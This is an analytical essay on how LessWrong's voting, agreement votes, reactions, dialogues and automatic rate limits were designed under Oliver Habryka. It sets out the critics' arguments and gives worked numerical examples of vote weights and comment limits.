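# Oliver Habryka's design philosophy for discussion on LessWrong

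## The relaunch of LessWrong and the case for unequal votes

LessWrong is an online forum for long essays and discussion about reasoning, artificial intelligence and the risk of human extinction. Oliver Habryka has led it since its relaunch in 2017–2018 and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs it. Under him, a small team has changed how readers vote and register disagreement, who may comment and how often, and what authors may do with AI-written text. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) set out the team's initial premise that culture and social incentives matter far more than any single feature, but that some properties of a platform make it hard for a good culture to grow. The team's example was Twitter, whose 140-character limit left almost no room for reasoned argument.

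Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, shared the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson. Around 2008 he was posting so many essays there that he left and founded LessWrong. He had mostly stopped leading it by about 2015, and the site declined quickly. Habryka described the decline to Daniel Filan in *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023). One hostile user created hundreds of fake accounts a day and used them to downvote everyone he disliked. LessWrong ran on an old copy of Reddit's code, which gave moderators no tools to stop this. They spent hours a day trying to undo votes, and at some point the site disabled downvoting. Habryka told Patrick McKenzie in *Bits and bricks* (2025) that trolls and spam nearly killed the site.

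Around the start of 2017, Habryka asked Matthew Graves, a user who held the title of "benevolent dictator for life" of LessWrong, if he could revive the site. Graves had no plans of his own and said yes. Habryka wrote most of the new site, though he says he was not much of a programmer. Ben Pace was co-lead, and Raymond Arnold helped part-time. Habryka also promised the core contributors that he would maintain the site for five years, because writers kept telling him they expected it to decline again.

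In the plan he published that year, Habryka suggested asking why LessWrong should have succeeded rather than why it had declined. In his view, any forum decays unless someone has the motivation, mandate and resources to prevent it, and for years nobody had all three. He also saw two more specific failures, drawn from a critique by the blogger Scott Alexander: the old site did not separate signal from noise, and it did not enforce its norms. Habryka did not much mind naive posts themselves. He compared them to the opinions of first-year undergraduates, which students need to voice and have corrected, but which the whole faculty need not read. Better voting was his main tool for letting people write such posts without showing them to everyone.

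### How a vote gets its weight

On LessWrong, karma means both the score a post or comment gets from votes and the running total a user has earned from them. If every account has one vote, someone with three hundred accounts has three hundred votes. The team's first answer to this problem was eigenkarma, a system in which the weight of a user's vote depends on how many trusted users have upvoted that user. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* listed eigenkarma under defences against trolls.

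The definition is circular, since trust comes from the trusted, but linear algebra can solve it. Let A(i,j) be the number of upvotes that user i has received from user j, and let w(i) be the weight of user i's vote. Eigenkarma asks for weights that satisfy

w(i) = (1/λ) × Σ over j of A(i,j) · w(j)

for some constant λ, so that the list of weights is an eigenvector of the table of upvotes. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way, by counting links from pages that themselves have many good links, and Habryka made the comparison himself. Fake accounts get little out of such a system if no trusted user ever upvotes them. They can still upvote one another, though, and a closed ring of them might keep its own scores afloat. One commenter in 2017 therefore urged the team to start the calculation from a few named accounts and to give up on looking fair.

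The version that shipped was simpler. Weighted voting gives more weight to votes from users with more karma, and in the 2017 scheme each vote was worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma. A user with 25 karma cast 2 points, one with 625 cast 4, and one with 15,625 cast 6. Karma is a crude stand-in for trust, and it favours people who post a lot. When a reader complained about this under the team's announcement, the reply was that rewarding quantity was partly deliberate, because it meant that setting up a fake account or coming back after a ban took more work.

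In 2018 the team tested a strong vote, which takes extra effort (click-and-hold on a computer, repeated taps on a phone) and counts for more than a normal vote. Normal votes on the test server ran from 1 to 3 points and strong votes from 1 to about 15. The developers had found the base-5 curve too coarse, so they picked numbers that felt right, which turned out to be close to a base-2 logarithm. In February 2020 the site capped the normal vote at 2. The scale below is based on the thresholds in LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page, last updated in April 2024, and appears next to the weights the 2017 formula would have produced.

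| Voter's karma | Any vote, 2017 formula | Normal vote now | Strong vote now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 2 | 13 |

A strong vote is worth at most 16 points, which requires 500,000 karma. At the thresholds between 100 and 100,000 karma, its value is within one point of log₂(karma) − 4, so each doubling of a user's karma adds roughly one point.

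Suppose eight newcomers with 5 karma each upvote a comment, giving it a score of 8, leaving aside the author's own vote. A veteran with 25,000 karma then gives it a strong downvote, worth 10 points, and the score drops to −2. Strong upvotes from the newcomers would not have prevented this, because a strong vote from a user with less than 10 karma is still worth only 1 point. A normal downvote from the veteran, worth 2 points, would have left the score at 6. Under the 2017 formula, the veteran could not choose between a normal and a strong vote. Every downvote from the veteran would have been worth about 6.3 points, leaving the score just under 2.

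The later system is more equal than the first for ordinary votes but much less equal for strong votes, which users cast by holding down the vote button. A veteran's influence now depends on how often they cast strong votes.

### Habryka's reasons and Arnold's

Habryka's main argument for weighting votes is that it keeps the electorate roughly constant, which he thought should increase readers' trust in the scores. In a 2023 discussion, he wrote that on most of the internet, the votes on any popular topic come from whoever turned up because it was popular. The top posts of many Reddit communities have little to do with the community, because they are the ones that reached Reddit's front page and drew in strangers. The meaning of a page's score then depends on who happened to vote on it.

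Habryka also wanted experienced users to have a heavier normal vote, so that people who knew the site's culture would send a stronger signal. According to Arnold, Habryka thought this quite important when they discussed it in 2018, while Arnold leaned towards fixing the normal vote at 1 and letting only the strong vote vary. The 2020 cap brought the system close to Arnold's position.

A user testing the strong vote complained that she could no longer tell from a score of 100 whether ten people or fifty had liked a post. Arnold replied that the team did not want authors to aim for the number of people. Counting likes, he argued, rewards writing that is "clickbaity, tribal, viral" or merely hard to object to, and he wanted to reward work that thoughtful readers judged really good. This is a reason to hide the number of voters, but it does not by itself support unequal votes, since a site could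 hide that number, or show an average instead of a sum, and still give everyone's vote the same weight. The case for unequal votes has to rest on Habryka's claim that long-standing users judge better, or at least more consistently, than casual visitors.

That claim is most plausible during a surge. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site with the same software and a similar vote scale, one user pointed out that a Reddit community about spreadsheets handles about three times the traffic with volunteer moderators and equal votes. Another replied that a spreadsheet community never has to get through a financial scandal or a week of hostile press. That is a fair argument for heavy weights during a few bad weeks, but the weights apply all year.

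### When status earns votes

The fiercest attack on weighted voting came from a user called Czynski in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (2021), whose title adapts Cato's call to destroy Carthage. Czynski starts from the premise that people shift their beliefs towards those of high-status members of their group, mostly without noticing, and argues that weighted voting extends this influence. Respected users already lend prestige to what they write. Weighted voting lets them also lend it to everything they upvote, and the site shows the result as a number beside the text.

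A reader who distrusts the numbers can hide them, but Czynski thought this nearly useless because the reader still knows that everyone else sees them. Czynski illustrated the problem with a party game in which players score by writing down the same answers as the others. Asked for insects, a sensible player writes "spider", even if everyone at the table knows that a spider is not an insect, because each player expects the others to write it. Similarly, a community can come to act as if its big names were always right while most members privately know better. Czynski's proposed remedies ranged from sorting comments by unweighted votes, to stopping comment karma from adding to vote strength, to abolishing votes on comments.

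A member of the LessWrong team agreed that weighting votes was a bet on the existing culture, and said the bet was going fairly well. The team listed several new writers who it said had written excellent posts, earned reputations and gone on to shape the site. It had also set up an annual review of older posts, so that karma from the first few days was not the only reward. Czynski was not persuaded, and found almost nothing of value on the site from the previous five years.

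Other readers asked for evidence. One wanted a few examples of high-quality posts by little-known users with strangely low scores. Another observed that poor content would not prove Czynski's point, since weighted voting might be keeping worse material out of view. This reader said Czynski had to show that outsiders' good posts were sinking, or that high-karma users judged worse than the rest. Nobody in the thread showed either. One commenter, who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong, partly recanted. They now thought status was a big downside that they should have foreseen, though perhaps not big enough to outweigh the benefits, and said that if they were starting a new forum they would try having no votes at all.

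A more mechanical version of the complaint comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, where Howard (2025), in *Poll*, described a loop in which popular views earn karma, karma increases voting power, and voting power makes the same views more popular. *Revisiting the karma system* adds that the most active users tend to be the most committed, and would lean towards the group's beliefs even with equal votes. One user there pointed out that a downvote lowers a comment's score and slightly reduces its author's future voting power, which gives a faction that wants to keep control a reason to downvote its opponents' old and unrelated posts.

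The logarithm weakens this loop considerably, because doubling one's karma adds very little voting power. Faction members with 20,000 karma each have strong votes worth 9 points, the same as members with 10,000, and they need 25,000 to reach 10. Czynski's complaint would hold even if vote weights differed only slightly, because it is about what readers infer from a score.

This reflects a disagreement about usernames, which Czynski thinks contaminate readers' judgment of a comment. People have often suggested to Habryka that the site hide usernames for a comment's first day so that readers judge only the words, but he refuses. In the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* he argues that knowing who wrote a comment is substantial evidence about whether a reply will be worth the effort, and that much of the discussion on LessWrong relies on trust between people who have read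 each other for years. Czynski and Habryka can both be right, and the balance between the two effects depends on how well karma tracks judgment, which neither of them measured.

### Restraint, and who can see a vote

When the team introduced strong votes, it conceded that nobody could stop a user from strong-voting everything. It hoped that good faith and the small nuisance of holding the button down would be enough. One commenter objected that a vague, unenforced limit gives influence to the people who ignore it. In 2023, another compared the system to elections in which voters score candidates on a scale, saying that an honest 6 out of 10 is a wasted vote and everyone learns to give 0 or 10.

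The vote weights support them. A user with 1,000 karma who strong-votes on every comment casts 6 points each time, while a veteran with 100,000 karma who uses only normal votes casts 2. Habryka weighted votes to amplify people who know the culture, but in this case the pushier user has three times the veteran's influence on each comment.

Several high-karma users replied that having stronger votes had made them more careful. One, whose strong vote was worth 10, used it on comments much less than they would have if it were worth 4, because most comments score between 0 and 10 and one strong vote would outweigh everyone else's. Another thought it unethical to exaggerate one's own voice, but added that this inhibition would disappear once enough other people strong-voted, or seemed to. The most detailed report, posted under LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page, comes from a user who reviewed six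 weeks of their own voting history and found that they had strong-voted on fewer than one or two comments in a hundred. They said they often use strong votes during community controversies, but none had occurred in those six weeks. If that is typical, high-karma users rarely strong-vote in quiet periods but do so more often during controversies, when a few points matter most.

The team considered ways to ask more of people casting strong votes or let them set a vote's strength more precisely. Voters could click once for each point, up to their maximum, attach a short private message, or sign strong votes with their names. The team judged the first option too fiddly and did not adopt the others at the time. It also ruled out punishing anyone for how they vote, so restraint is voluntary. A moderator gave good reasons for this, writing that votes are useful as independent judgments and that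 disciplining a voter would mean discussing that person's votes in public.

Votes are secret, but readers can sometimes guess who cast a large one, which also weakens independence. If a comment loses 12 points at once, the likeliest explanation is a voter with between 75,000 and 100,000 karma, and in a two-person argument everyone can guess who that is. A high-karma user raised this problem in 2018. They said that strong-voting on someone in mid-conversation felt more awkward than signing a vote openly, because the other person would probably know and neither could be sure. They found their heavy vote a burden and suggested capping it at 5. A team member replied that in two weeks of testing they had generally been unable to tell who was voting, and suggested adding a few random points to each score to hide individual votes. The user was not reassured and thought the drawbacks of random scores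 were too great. A cap would have solved most of this problem and much of the restraint problem, but a vote today can still be worth as much as 16 points.

### A handful of voters, deep in a thread

Habryka himself has supplied evidence against heavy strong votes. In August 2025 he published *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, mainly to explain why he was excluding a prolific critic for three years, and included a section on voting. It describes threads that start with a low-effort criticism at the top of a comment section. The criticism usually gets upvoted, since readers rarely downvote a question, but fewer people vote on each further reply. About three levels down, Habryka wrote, basically all the votes come from LessWrong's moderators and a very small set of extremely active users with a strong interest in the critic. If the moderators abstain, the scores on the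 post author's replies all fall while the critic's rise. If they vote, scores swing wildly in both directions, because everyone left in the thread has a very heavy vote. The post's author takes these scores to be the judgment of the whole site.

Habryka hedged this account, saying he was "not confident this is really what's going on". He does not look at vote data, and votes are anonymous even to administrators except when they investigate extreme abuse such as mass downvoting or fake accounts. He was also a party to the quarrel, since the moderators are one of the two groups he describes. His account is worth little as a measurement but more as an admission by the system's chief designer, and it fits the voter who saves strong votes for controversies.

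It also shows the limit of his argument about crowds. Weighting protects a score from a flood of strangers, but no strangers are voting three replies down. With only four voters left and strong votes worth 10 points each, the weights don't stabilise the score and instead make each person's mood count for more. The team's hope that the scheme would discourage superficial criticism also looks doubtful here. In 2018 a moderator wanted to stop such criticism from being a reliable way to gain karma and, with it, control over the site, but seven years later Habryka was describing low-effort criticism that reliably got upvoted.

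The remedies Habryka considered were bans, which also take away a user's votes, and limits on how often a user may vote. He did not propose reducing the weight of strong votes, which would be the obvious remedy if the diagnosis is right. That would weaken both camps equally, including moderators. It would also have a drawback on busy posts, where heavy votes may be having the effect he wants, so a cap that applied only to comments, or only where few people have voted, seems better to try first.

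Neither Habryka's post nor Czynski's thread includes figures on how concentrated the votes are. In the 2023 discussion, one participant guessed that the heaviest strong vote in use was 10 points and that two or three people had it. Someone else checked the code and found that Yudkowsky's was 13. Even people close to the system were guessing at the maximum vote weight, so nobody should be confident about the system's effects.

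LessWrong could settle much of this from its own records. It could recompute every score with equal votes and report how often the order of comments changes, separately for busy posts and for replies three or more levels deep. Where the two orders differ, readers who see neither the scores nor the names could judge which comments are better. If they prefer the weighted order, Habryka is right that karma tracks judgment. If they prefer the equal one, or prefer the weighted order on front-page posts but not in deep threads, the scale needs changing at least in part. To test Czynski's claim about social proof, the team would also need to run an experiment, showing some readers weighted scores and others unweighted scores for the same new posts, then comparing what each group upvotes. In 2018 a user asked for something much simpler, a list of posts ranked by the ratio of low-karma to high-karma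 voters, and a team member thought it "neat and probably worth doing". None of this would require anyone to read an individual's votes, provided that the team combined the top few karma bands, some of which may contain only one person.

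## Separate channels for agreement, reactions and conversation

Weighted voting doesn't distinguish approval of a comment from agreement with it. In *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, Habryka wrote that he often wanted to upvote a comment so that its author would write more like it, but also to downvote it because its argument had a serious flaw that might mislead other readers. He thought many people upvote only what they agree with. That gives a strong advantage to arguments for what readers already believe, though the most valuable comments are probably rigorous arguments for unpopular positions.

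*Improving on the Karma System* (2021) added that a single total does not distinguish controversy from indifference. A comment with fifty upvotes and fifty downvotes of equal weight shows the same score as one that nobody voted on.

Habryka sketched a remedy with two votes, one for approval and one for agreement, in which only approval would affect karma and the order of comments. He wrote that the idea would most likely prove too complicated to be worth having, "as 90% of feature ideas do".

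### From five votes down to two

In one early trial, voters gave each comment an "overall" vote and a separate one for agreement. The trial took place under a post by the user jessicata that discussed psychosis and suicides among named people. The team had asked her first, and chose the thread because discussions of that kind tended to go badly under ordinary voting. One reader thought it was an inappropriate place for an experiment. To test the combination of votes least likely to occur naturally, someone posted "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!", and readers agreed with the comment but downvoted it overall.

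In January 2022 Jim Babcock, posting as jimrandomh (2022), tried a much bigger change in *Open Thread*. He added four votes to the usual one, on whether a comment was true, was clear, hit the mark, and sought truth or conflict, along with emoji for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. Babcock called the voting system a "culture-shaping tool" because anyone who hovered over it would learn what the team thought made a good comment, even without voting. In the top-scoring reply, Zach Stein-Perlman described a reaction close to "hate it". He said that voting and reading both took longer, and he expected to write worse comments if he had to keep thinking about four extra scores. Another user found the votes too correlated to be worth separating, and disliked that "seeks conflict" attributes a motive to the author.

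The team went back to two votes, tested them on more than fifteen threads, and turned them on for all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. The karma vote stayed on the left of each comment and the agreement vote appeared on the right. Both come in normal and strong versions. An agreement vote changes neither the author's karma nor the comment's place in the thread.

Ben Pace announced the change and explained why he liked it. *Add Agree/Disagree Voting*, a post requesting the same feature on the discussion forum The Motte, later quoted his reasons. Pace now felt comfortable upvoting a good comment whose truth he doubted, because nobody would think he was endorsing it as true. He could also agree strongly with a comment without rewarding its author for "repeating a common position at length". People with incompatible but valuable ideas about how advanced AI will develop could all earn karma.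 A downvote for belittling someone no longer looked like punishment for an unfashionable opinion. Pace had already seen comments with positive karma that readers had "disagreed to hell", and he thought readers would previously have downvoted them heavily.

These benefits depend on keeping agreement out of karma. Otherwise, as one commenter warned, people would have an incentive to write uncontroversial comments. But a critic of the change thought agreement should affect ranking. This user had always voted on roughly the product of how glad they were that a comment existed and how much they agreed with it, and wanted to recommend comments more when they agreed with them. The reply was that a reader exploring a topic gains most from surprising information, while someone who has asked a question just wants the answer, and that voters would probably upvote a right answer anyway. That last point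 is a large concession to the critic, because it relies on people letting their view of what is true affect their karma votes.

### Sabien's objections

The harshest critic was Duncan Sabien, who wrote essays for the site. He wanted a single control with four buttons, so that one click would record both whether a comment was good and whether it was true. He predicted that with two separate votes, most people would use the first and largely ignore the second. Another commenter also preferred one click, but pointed out that Sabien's design allowed only nine combinations, while the launched system allows 25, with five values for each vote. Sabien's design also made voters answer both questions at once, so a reader could not thank an expert for an explanation without endorsing it.

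Sabien also wanted the second vote to be about truth. He did not trust most users to treat "agree" as "true", and feared the button would measure how closely a commenter resembled the group. Habryka replied that the two labels meant the same mental action to him, and offered to put "true" and "false" in the explanatory text beside the button.

They then had trouble with sentences of the form "I believe X". Voting "true" might mean only that the speaker does believe X, whereas voting "agree" means that the voter believes X too. Sabien's rule was not to cast an agreement vote on such sentences. Habryka said that this would remove about 80% of the button's value for him, because he puts "I think" in front of almost everything that isn't obvious. Said Achmiz supplied test cases such as "I strongly feel that penguins are the noblest of God's creatures." Nobody can call that false without accusing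 the speaker of lying or self-deception, but plenty of people might disagree with it. One commenter suggested defining agreement as "I could also say this truthfully", which Habryka liked. Another doubted that voters would read a label closely enough for the definition to matter.

Habryka's choice of label seems right to me only in that it handles hedged sentences better. It doesn't address Sabien's deeper worry about how people behave when they vote.

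Sabien's last objection was that seeing one of his comments at +8 karma and −9 agreement gave him an "ok just never comment on LW again" feeling, which ordinary downvotes did not. He could not tell whether readers thought he was good but wrong, or whether different people had cast the two sets of votes. Another commenter, by contrast, was typically happy to get disagreement on a comment that people had also upvoted.

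Strong votes made disagreement sting more. One participant felt an agreement score of −10 as a "status punch", then calmed down after learning that it came from a single person. Habryka's argument for giving experienced users heavier votes applies poorly to agreement, because agreement voting works more like an opinion poll and a reader who sees −10 naturally imagines ten people. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the same forum, instead shows the number of people on each side, such as 10:1, and displays the weighted total when readers hover over it. These counts also let readers distinguish a split audience from one that didn't vote, which they can't do from LessWrong's own agreement total.

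### The predictions of 2022

Sabien predicted that the agreement vote would fall into disuse, but another commenter predicted that people would use it "a ton, reliably, forever". Someone else offered to bet that the two scores would move together on most comments and diverge only in a narrow range of cases, such as excellent arguments for unpopular views.

The day after LessWrong launched agreement voting, David Reinstein (2022) proposed in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* that the Effective Altruism Forum copy it, and the forum did so that September. Its team had planned to let authors opt in first, but found this so slow that it felt it was "wasting a great tool". One user commented on the announcement that they could not imagine strongly disagreeing with something and still wanting more people to see it. Someone replied that this comment was itself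 an example, because it deserved an upvote for contributing and a disagreement vote for being wrong. The user enjoyed the irony but maintained that their two votes would match in the vast majority of cases.

The would-be bettor was probably right, at least on that forum. *overall karma vs agreement karma* reports a "strong relationship" between the two scores. A reader there offered two explanations. People may overrate comments they agree with, which is the bias the second vote was supposed to remove. Or true comments may tend to be useful and also to win agreement, in which case the correlation is harmless.

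The ballot's design also makes the two scores more correlated. LessWrong's trial had asked voters for their "overall feeling" about a comment, which can include agreement, and in 2023 one user was surprised to learn that "overall" was meant literally. Because both scores are weighted sums, a popular comment with many readers can accumulate points on both. A better test would be to count how often the two scores have opposite signs, and to check whether the comments with high karma and low agreement are the rigorous, unpopular arguments Habryka hoped to protect.

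In 2023, a LessWrong developer said that agreement votes had not really isolated groupthink, though they helped "distinguish it a bit", and that the most natural thing was still to strong-upvote whatever appealed to one's own tribe. The developer had once imagined making the biggest, most satisfying button count for nothing in the long run and adding a duller one to reward good reasoning, but the team had basically not built this.

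The second vote survived, contrary to Habryka's expectation, and Sabien was too pessimistic about whether people would use it. He was closer to right in doubting that voters would keep the two questions separate.

The prediction that a click would replace a reasoned reply is the hardest to check. One commenter had liked LessWrong without an agree button because anyone who disagreed had to write out why, and so had to think. *Lauren Maria's Shortform* made the same complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people could now disagree without "actually substantiating" it. People raised this worry again about reacts.

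### Reacts and the reader who says nothing

In April 2019 Wei Dai, a long-standing user, commented under Ruby's *Speaking for myself* (2019) that it was frustrating when people on the site said they were open to argument but didn't respond when Dai gave them one. Habryka replied that Raymond Arnold had been advocating short labelled reactions, like those on Discord, and that for Dai's purpose it would matter who had reacted. Reacts accordingly show users' names, unlike votes, which are anonymous.

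Vladimir Nesov objected in the same thread that approval and agreement were both "toxic dimensions" for judging a discussion, and proposed lucid/confused and relevant/misleading instead. Habryka asked whether those dimensions were more toxic than whatever an upvote currently meant, and worried that Nesov's labels would be much harder to explain. Habryka's main fear about reacts was clutter, and he also expected difficulty finding icons for concepts as abstract as agreement.

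Another aim was to make criticism easier to give. *FB/Discord Style Reacts* pointed out that explaining a downvote takes effort, and that the voter may then have to defend the explanation. A click for "this comment seemed a bit confused" or "mean spirited" would at least give the author some idea of the problem.

The team tried reacts in a single open thread in May 2023. The developer who introduced them argued that LessWrong mutes praise by accident, because people who like a comment silently upvote it, while people who dislike it write a reply. The reception therefore looks colder to the author than it was. The developer also found a list of respected names more motivating than a high score. Like Babcock's ballot, the menu of reacts was meant to teach people what to aim for.

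A few days later, Ruby let authors turn on reacts for their own posts (*You now can enable reacts on your own posts!*, 2023). In 2022 Ruby had asked for no yellow faces, to preserve the look of the site, and the new icons were small, muted drawings for moves in an argument, such as "changed my mind" or "missed the point". Habryka had been right to worry about icons. An elephant meant a request for more information, a brick wall meant "concrete", and several people mistook the pillar that meant "support" for a rubbish bin.

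In June the team added the ability to react to selected passages. A reader selects some words in a comment and picks an icon, and anyone who hovers over that icon sees the words highlighted. This deals with a weakness of agreement votes, which give one number to a comment that may make several claims.

Readers can dispute a react by casting an antireact, a vote of −1 that shows the voter's name. Once the antireacts equal or outnumber the reacts of that type, the icon is hidden unless someone hovers. The developer reasoned that "missed the point", unlike a smiley, can be mistaken. One critic found this lopsided because a reader who casts an antireact against "concrete" only suppresses someone else's opinion, without calling the comment vague. The critic would have preferred a react for the opposite view.

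The most contested icons were those for ending a conversation. According to a comment under *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting*, Dai was among those who had asked for "Not planning to respond", and "I already addressed this" was for authors tired of objections their post had already answered. One user thought both were rude, like texting "ok" in reply to a long, detailed message. Others welcomed them as a structured way to say goodbye. They address Dai's original complaint clearly better than silence does, but they don't show whether the argument was any good.

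The evidence on how people used reacts is mostly anecdotal. One user estimated that at least a third of the "I checked, it's false" reacts they had seen expressed plain disagreement, although the react's description says it is for readers who have looked something up. Someone who received one called it a "quasi-authoritative" frowny face and would have preferred a reply. The developer who had been lukewarm about agreement votes answered that people compare reacts with an ideal, substantive reply that busy readers would never have written.

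For a time, the team turned reacts on by default for half of new posts. Comparing the amount written under each half, as one reader had suggested, would have roughly shown whether reacts affected how much people wrote. The team then turned them on for every new post, partly because it expected too few posts and comments for an interesting comparison. That may well have been true over a few weeks, but the team could have run a longer trial.

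The Effective Altruism Forum built its own set of reactions. *Feedback requested* (Phadke, Hasselblad and Clifford, 2023) starts with the positive feedback that writers receive after putting many hours into a post. That is closer to the LessWrong developer's point about muted praise than to Dai's point about silence. The forum launched reactions on comments first and extended them to posts once the reactions had become more popular.

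### Dialogues

A comment thread also has an audience that can join in at any moment. Dialogues, which LessWrong opened to everyone in October 2023, limit the exchange to an author and one or more people they invite. The participants write to each other in a shared draft, then publish the result. Each can see what the others are typing and start on an answer early, but the etiquette is to let the other person publish their message first. If one participant edits another's words, the edit becomes a suggestion that the other can accept or reject.

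The announcement's main argument was that writing for one person is easier than writing for anyone who might read. The writer can leave out what the partner already knows, and readers get nuance they would otherwise only overhear in conversation. Habryka offered to spend five to ten hours on a dialogue with anyone who had written good posts or done other impressive things. One topic he suggested was the basic case that AI threatens human survival, explained slowly and without relying on long chains of earlier essays.

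Readers also cannot vote on individual replies in a dialogue, which keeps a few heavy voters from deciding each reply's score. One user saw this as a drawback, thinking such votes would bring participants more karma and help readers skip to the best parts. Another wanted conversations to branch, since two people who disagree on several points must otherwise drop some of them or write ever longer messages. One user found dialogues harder to produce than comments, while another said that theirs had all taken substantially less time than almost any of their posts.

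Finding a dialogue partner was harder than using the editor. Under *Announcing Dialogues*, the team asked readers to brainstorm questions for a few minutes, post them and wait for messages. The team then automated the search with a matching page, described in *New LessWrong feature* and built by a group that included Habryka. Users ticked the names of people they would like to talk to, and the site revealed only mutual ticks. It then asked both people about topics and format and set up a draft. To help users choose, the page listed the authors they had upvoted most over the previous 18 months and how often they had agreed with them. The lead developer also wanted to look for people who upvote each other but disagree, a pattern that a single karma vote could not have revealed.

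This use of voting records alarmed some readers. The team had discussed showing users a few names that were somewhat more likely to include people who had ticked them. Seeing a name could multiply the odds that the person had ticked the user by no more than five, for example from 1 to 20 to 5 to 20, a probability of 20%. One critic cited research that had re-identified Netflix customers from supposedly anonymous film ratings, and argued that a team making such decisions case by case would eventually make a mistake. The critic wanted the team to use only public data or data that users had opted in to sharing. The team had not built the feature, and replied that the most anyone could learn was who had ticked them.

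A more ordinary problem was that ticking a name required too much enthusiasm. Two users said they would gladly talk to almost anyone who brought a topic, but they had none to propose themselves, so they did not want to tick the box. Another assumed that their best matches were too busy with important research to be disturbed. Hiding the ticks spares people a visible rejection, but it also hides interest that might have encouraged these users to start a conversation.

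Few people seem to have learned to use the dialogue format. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reported 558 responses to the 2023 community survey. Only 20% of respondents said they could make a dialogue, despite heavy promotion, according to the background note to a prediction-market question, *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how …*. That would be about 110 people if everyone answered, and people who fill in a community survey are probably keener than the average reader. The launch version had a button in the main menu for starting a dialogue, but by March 2024 a user was explaining to others that they had to start one from another person's profile.

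Dialogues could be good even though few people used them. Traders on the same prediction market gave one between Holly Elmore and Rob Miles an 83% chance of reaching the top fifty in LessWrong's review of 2023. But a dialogue needs two willing people, a topic and several free hours, while a reader can cast an agreement vote with one click.

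## Limiting who may comment, and how often

Only invited people can take part in a dialogue. In ordinary threads, where anyone can reply, the team has relied since 2023 on rate limits, which cap how often a user may post or comment.

The team turned to rate limits because newcomers were arriving to talk about AI. By April 2023 traffic had doubled in a year, and many more people came after Yudkowsky wrote about AI in *Time* magazine. Raymond Arnold thought the newcomers were interested in AI but not especially attached to the site's standards of argument. Like Habryka in 2017, Arnold compared the site to a university, but his point was that universities do not admit everyone.

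Moderators had few options between a ban and doing nothing. One moderator recalled that for years the team kept a growing list of users who seemed to need some intervention, but felt that a ban was too harsh and eventually clicked "approve". Arnold wanted a milder tool that could slow down a heated thread, restrain a persistent problem user or give newcomers time to learn the norms.

At first moderators set the limits by hand. They looked up fairly new users whose last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma. If a user's comments seemed poor, they limited that user to one comment a day. One of these users pointed out that a brand-new account would have had more freedom. Habryka replied that opening a second account to get around a limit was grounds for a permanent ban.

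### Arnold's automatic limits

Arnold then designed a system that sets limits from votes, described in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. It looks at a user's total karma, the number of people who have downvoted their recent work, and their "recent karma", which is the net score of their last 20 posts and comments without their own votes. The harshest comment limit counts only the part of recent karma that comes from the past month's writing. These were the main thresholds on 25 January 2025:

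| User's karma | Separate downvoters required | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | None | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total −1 or lower | None | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Recent −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent −15 or lower, total 500 or lower | 4 | 1 comment every three days |
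| Past month −30 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 comment a week |

Posts have a similar series of escalating limits, the strictest of which is one post every four weeks. Arnold later added a note restricting the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, because the team had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid mistakes. The list still shows some limits without that condition, so an established user cannot tell from it exactly which ones apply.

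Suppose a newcomer writes five comments that earn one point each. She now has 5 karma and can comment freely. A reader with 1,000 karma strong-downvotes one of the comments, which takes 6 points off her total and leaves her at −1, so she may write only one comment a day. She uses the next one to argue back, and four more readers downvote her by a total of 14 points. Her total and recent karma are now both −15, with five downvoters, and she has to wait three days to comment again. Suppose each later comment earns 2 points. After the first, she can again comment once a day. Her karma rises above zero with the eighth and returns to 5 with the tenth, about eleven days after the argument.

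That case is optimistic, since Arnold observes that most comments get no votes. If nobody votes on hers, her total stays negative and she remains under a limit indefinitely. Arnold compared the negative-karma rule to a spam filter that sometimes catches the wrong person but does little damage, and he apologised to newcomers who had posted in good faith. Under the published rules, the negative-karma limit for newcomers does not require several downvoters, and one strong downvote was enough to limit the user in this example. A moderator nevertheless later assured a complaining user that a single downvote could not trigger a limit, saying that the rules require several downvoters.

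### Complaints from limited users

The user bhauth, whom the system had limited, responded with "pro tips" that advised users to strong-downvote foolish comments on their posts and not reply to them. Bhauth also told users to avoid writing comments that nobody will vote on, because these push their upvoted comments out of the last 20, and not to state a fact unless enough readers already know it. Bhauth advised users who were already limited to use their allowance on comments that would attract no votes, until their unpopular ones dropped out of the count.

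All of these would make the forum worse, and another reader concluded that the system was creating "extremely bad incentives". A moderator conceded that the downvoter requirement did not work well. Anyone who writes a lot collects a few downvoters, even if readers mostly like their comments, so a single opponent's strong vote can trigger a restriction. The moderator suggested a separate button to say that a person should comment less overall, but bhauth doubted that voters would use it objectively or check the person's history first. Arnold's later restriction helps more, because it spares most established users the harshest steps and filler comments cannot raise a negative total.

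The 20-comment window is also poorly suited to the hourly limit, which Arnold meant to make people pause during a heated exchange. One user complained that their last 20 comments went back months.

A more serious complaint is that the system punishes unpopular claims that are true. bhauth pointed to a technical comment that, in bhauth's view, readers had downvoted out of ignorance. The moderator agreed that the problem was real, but said that cranks also make technical-looking claims and drive away people doing real work. Agreement votes do not count towards the limits. This should protect unpopular claims, but only if voters keep disagreement out of their karma votes.

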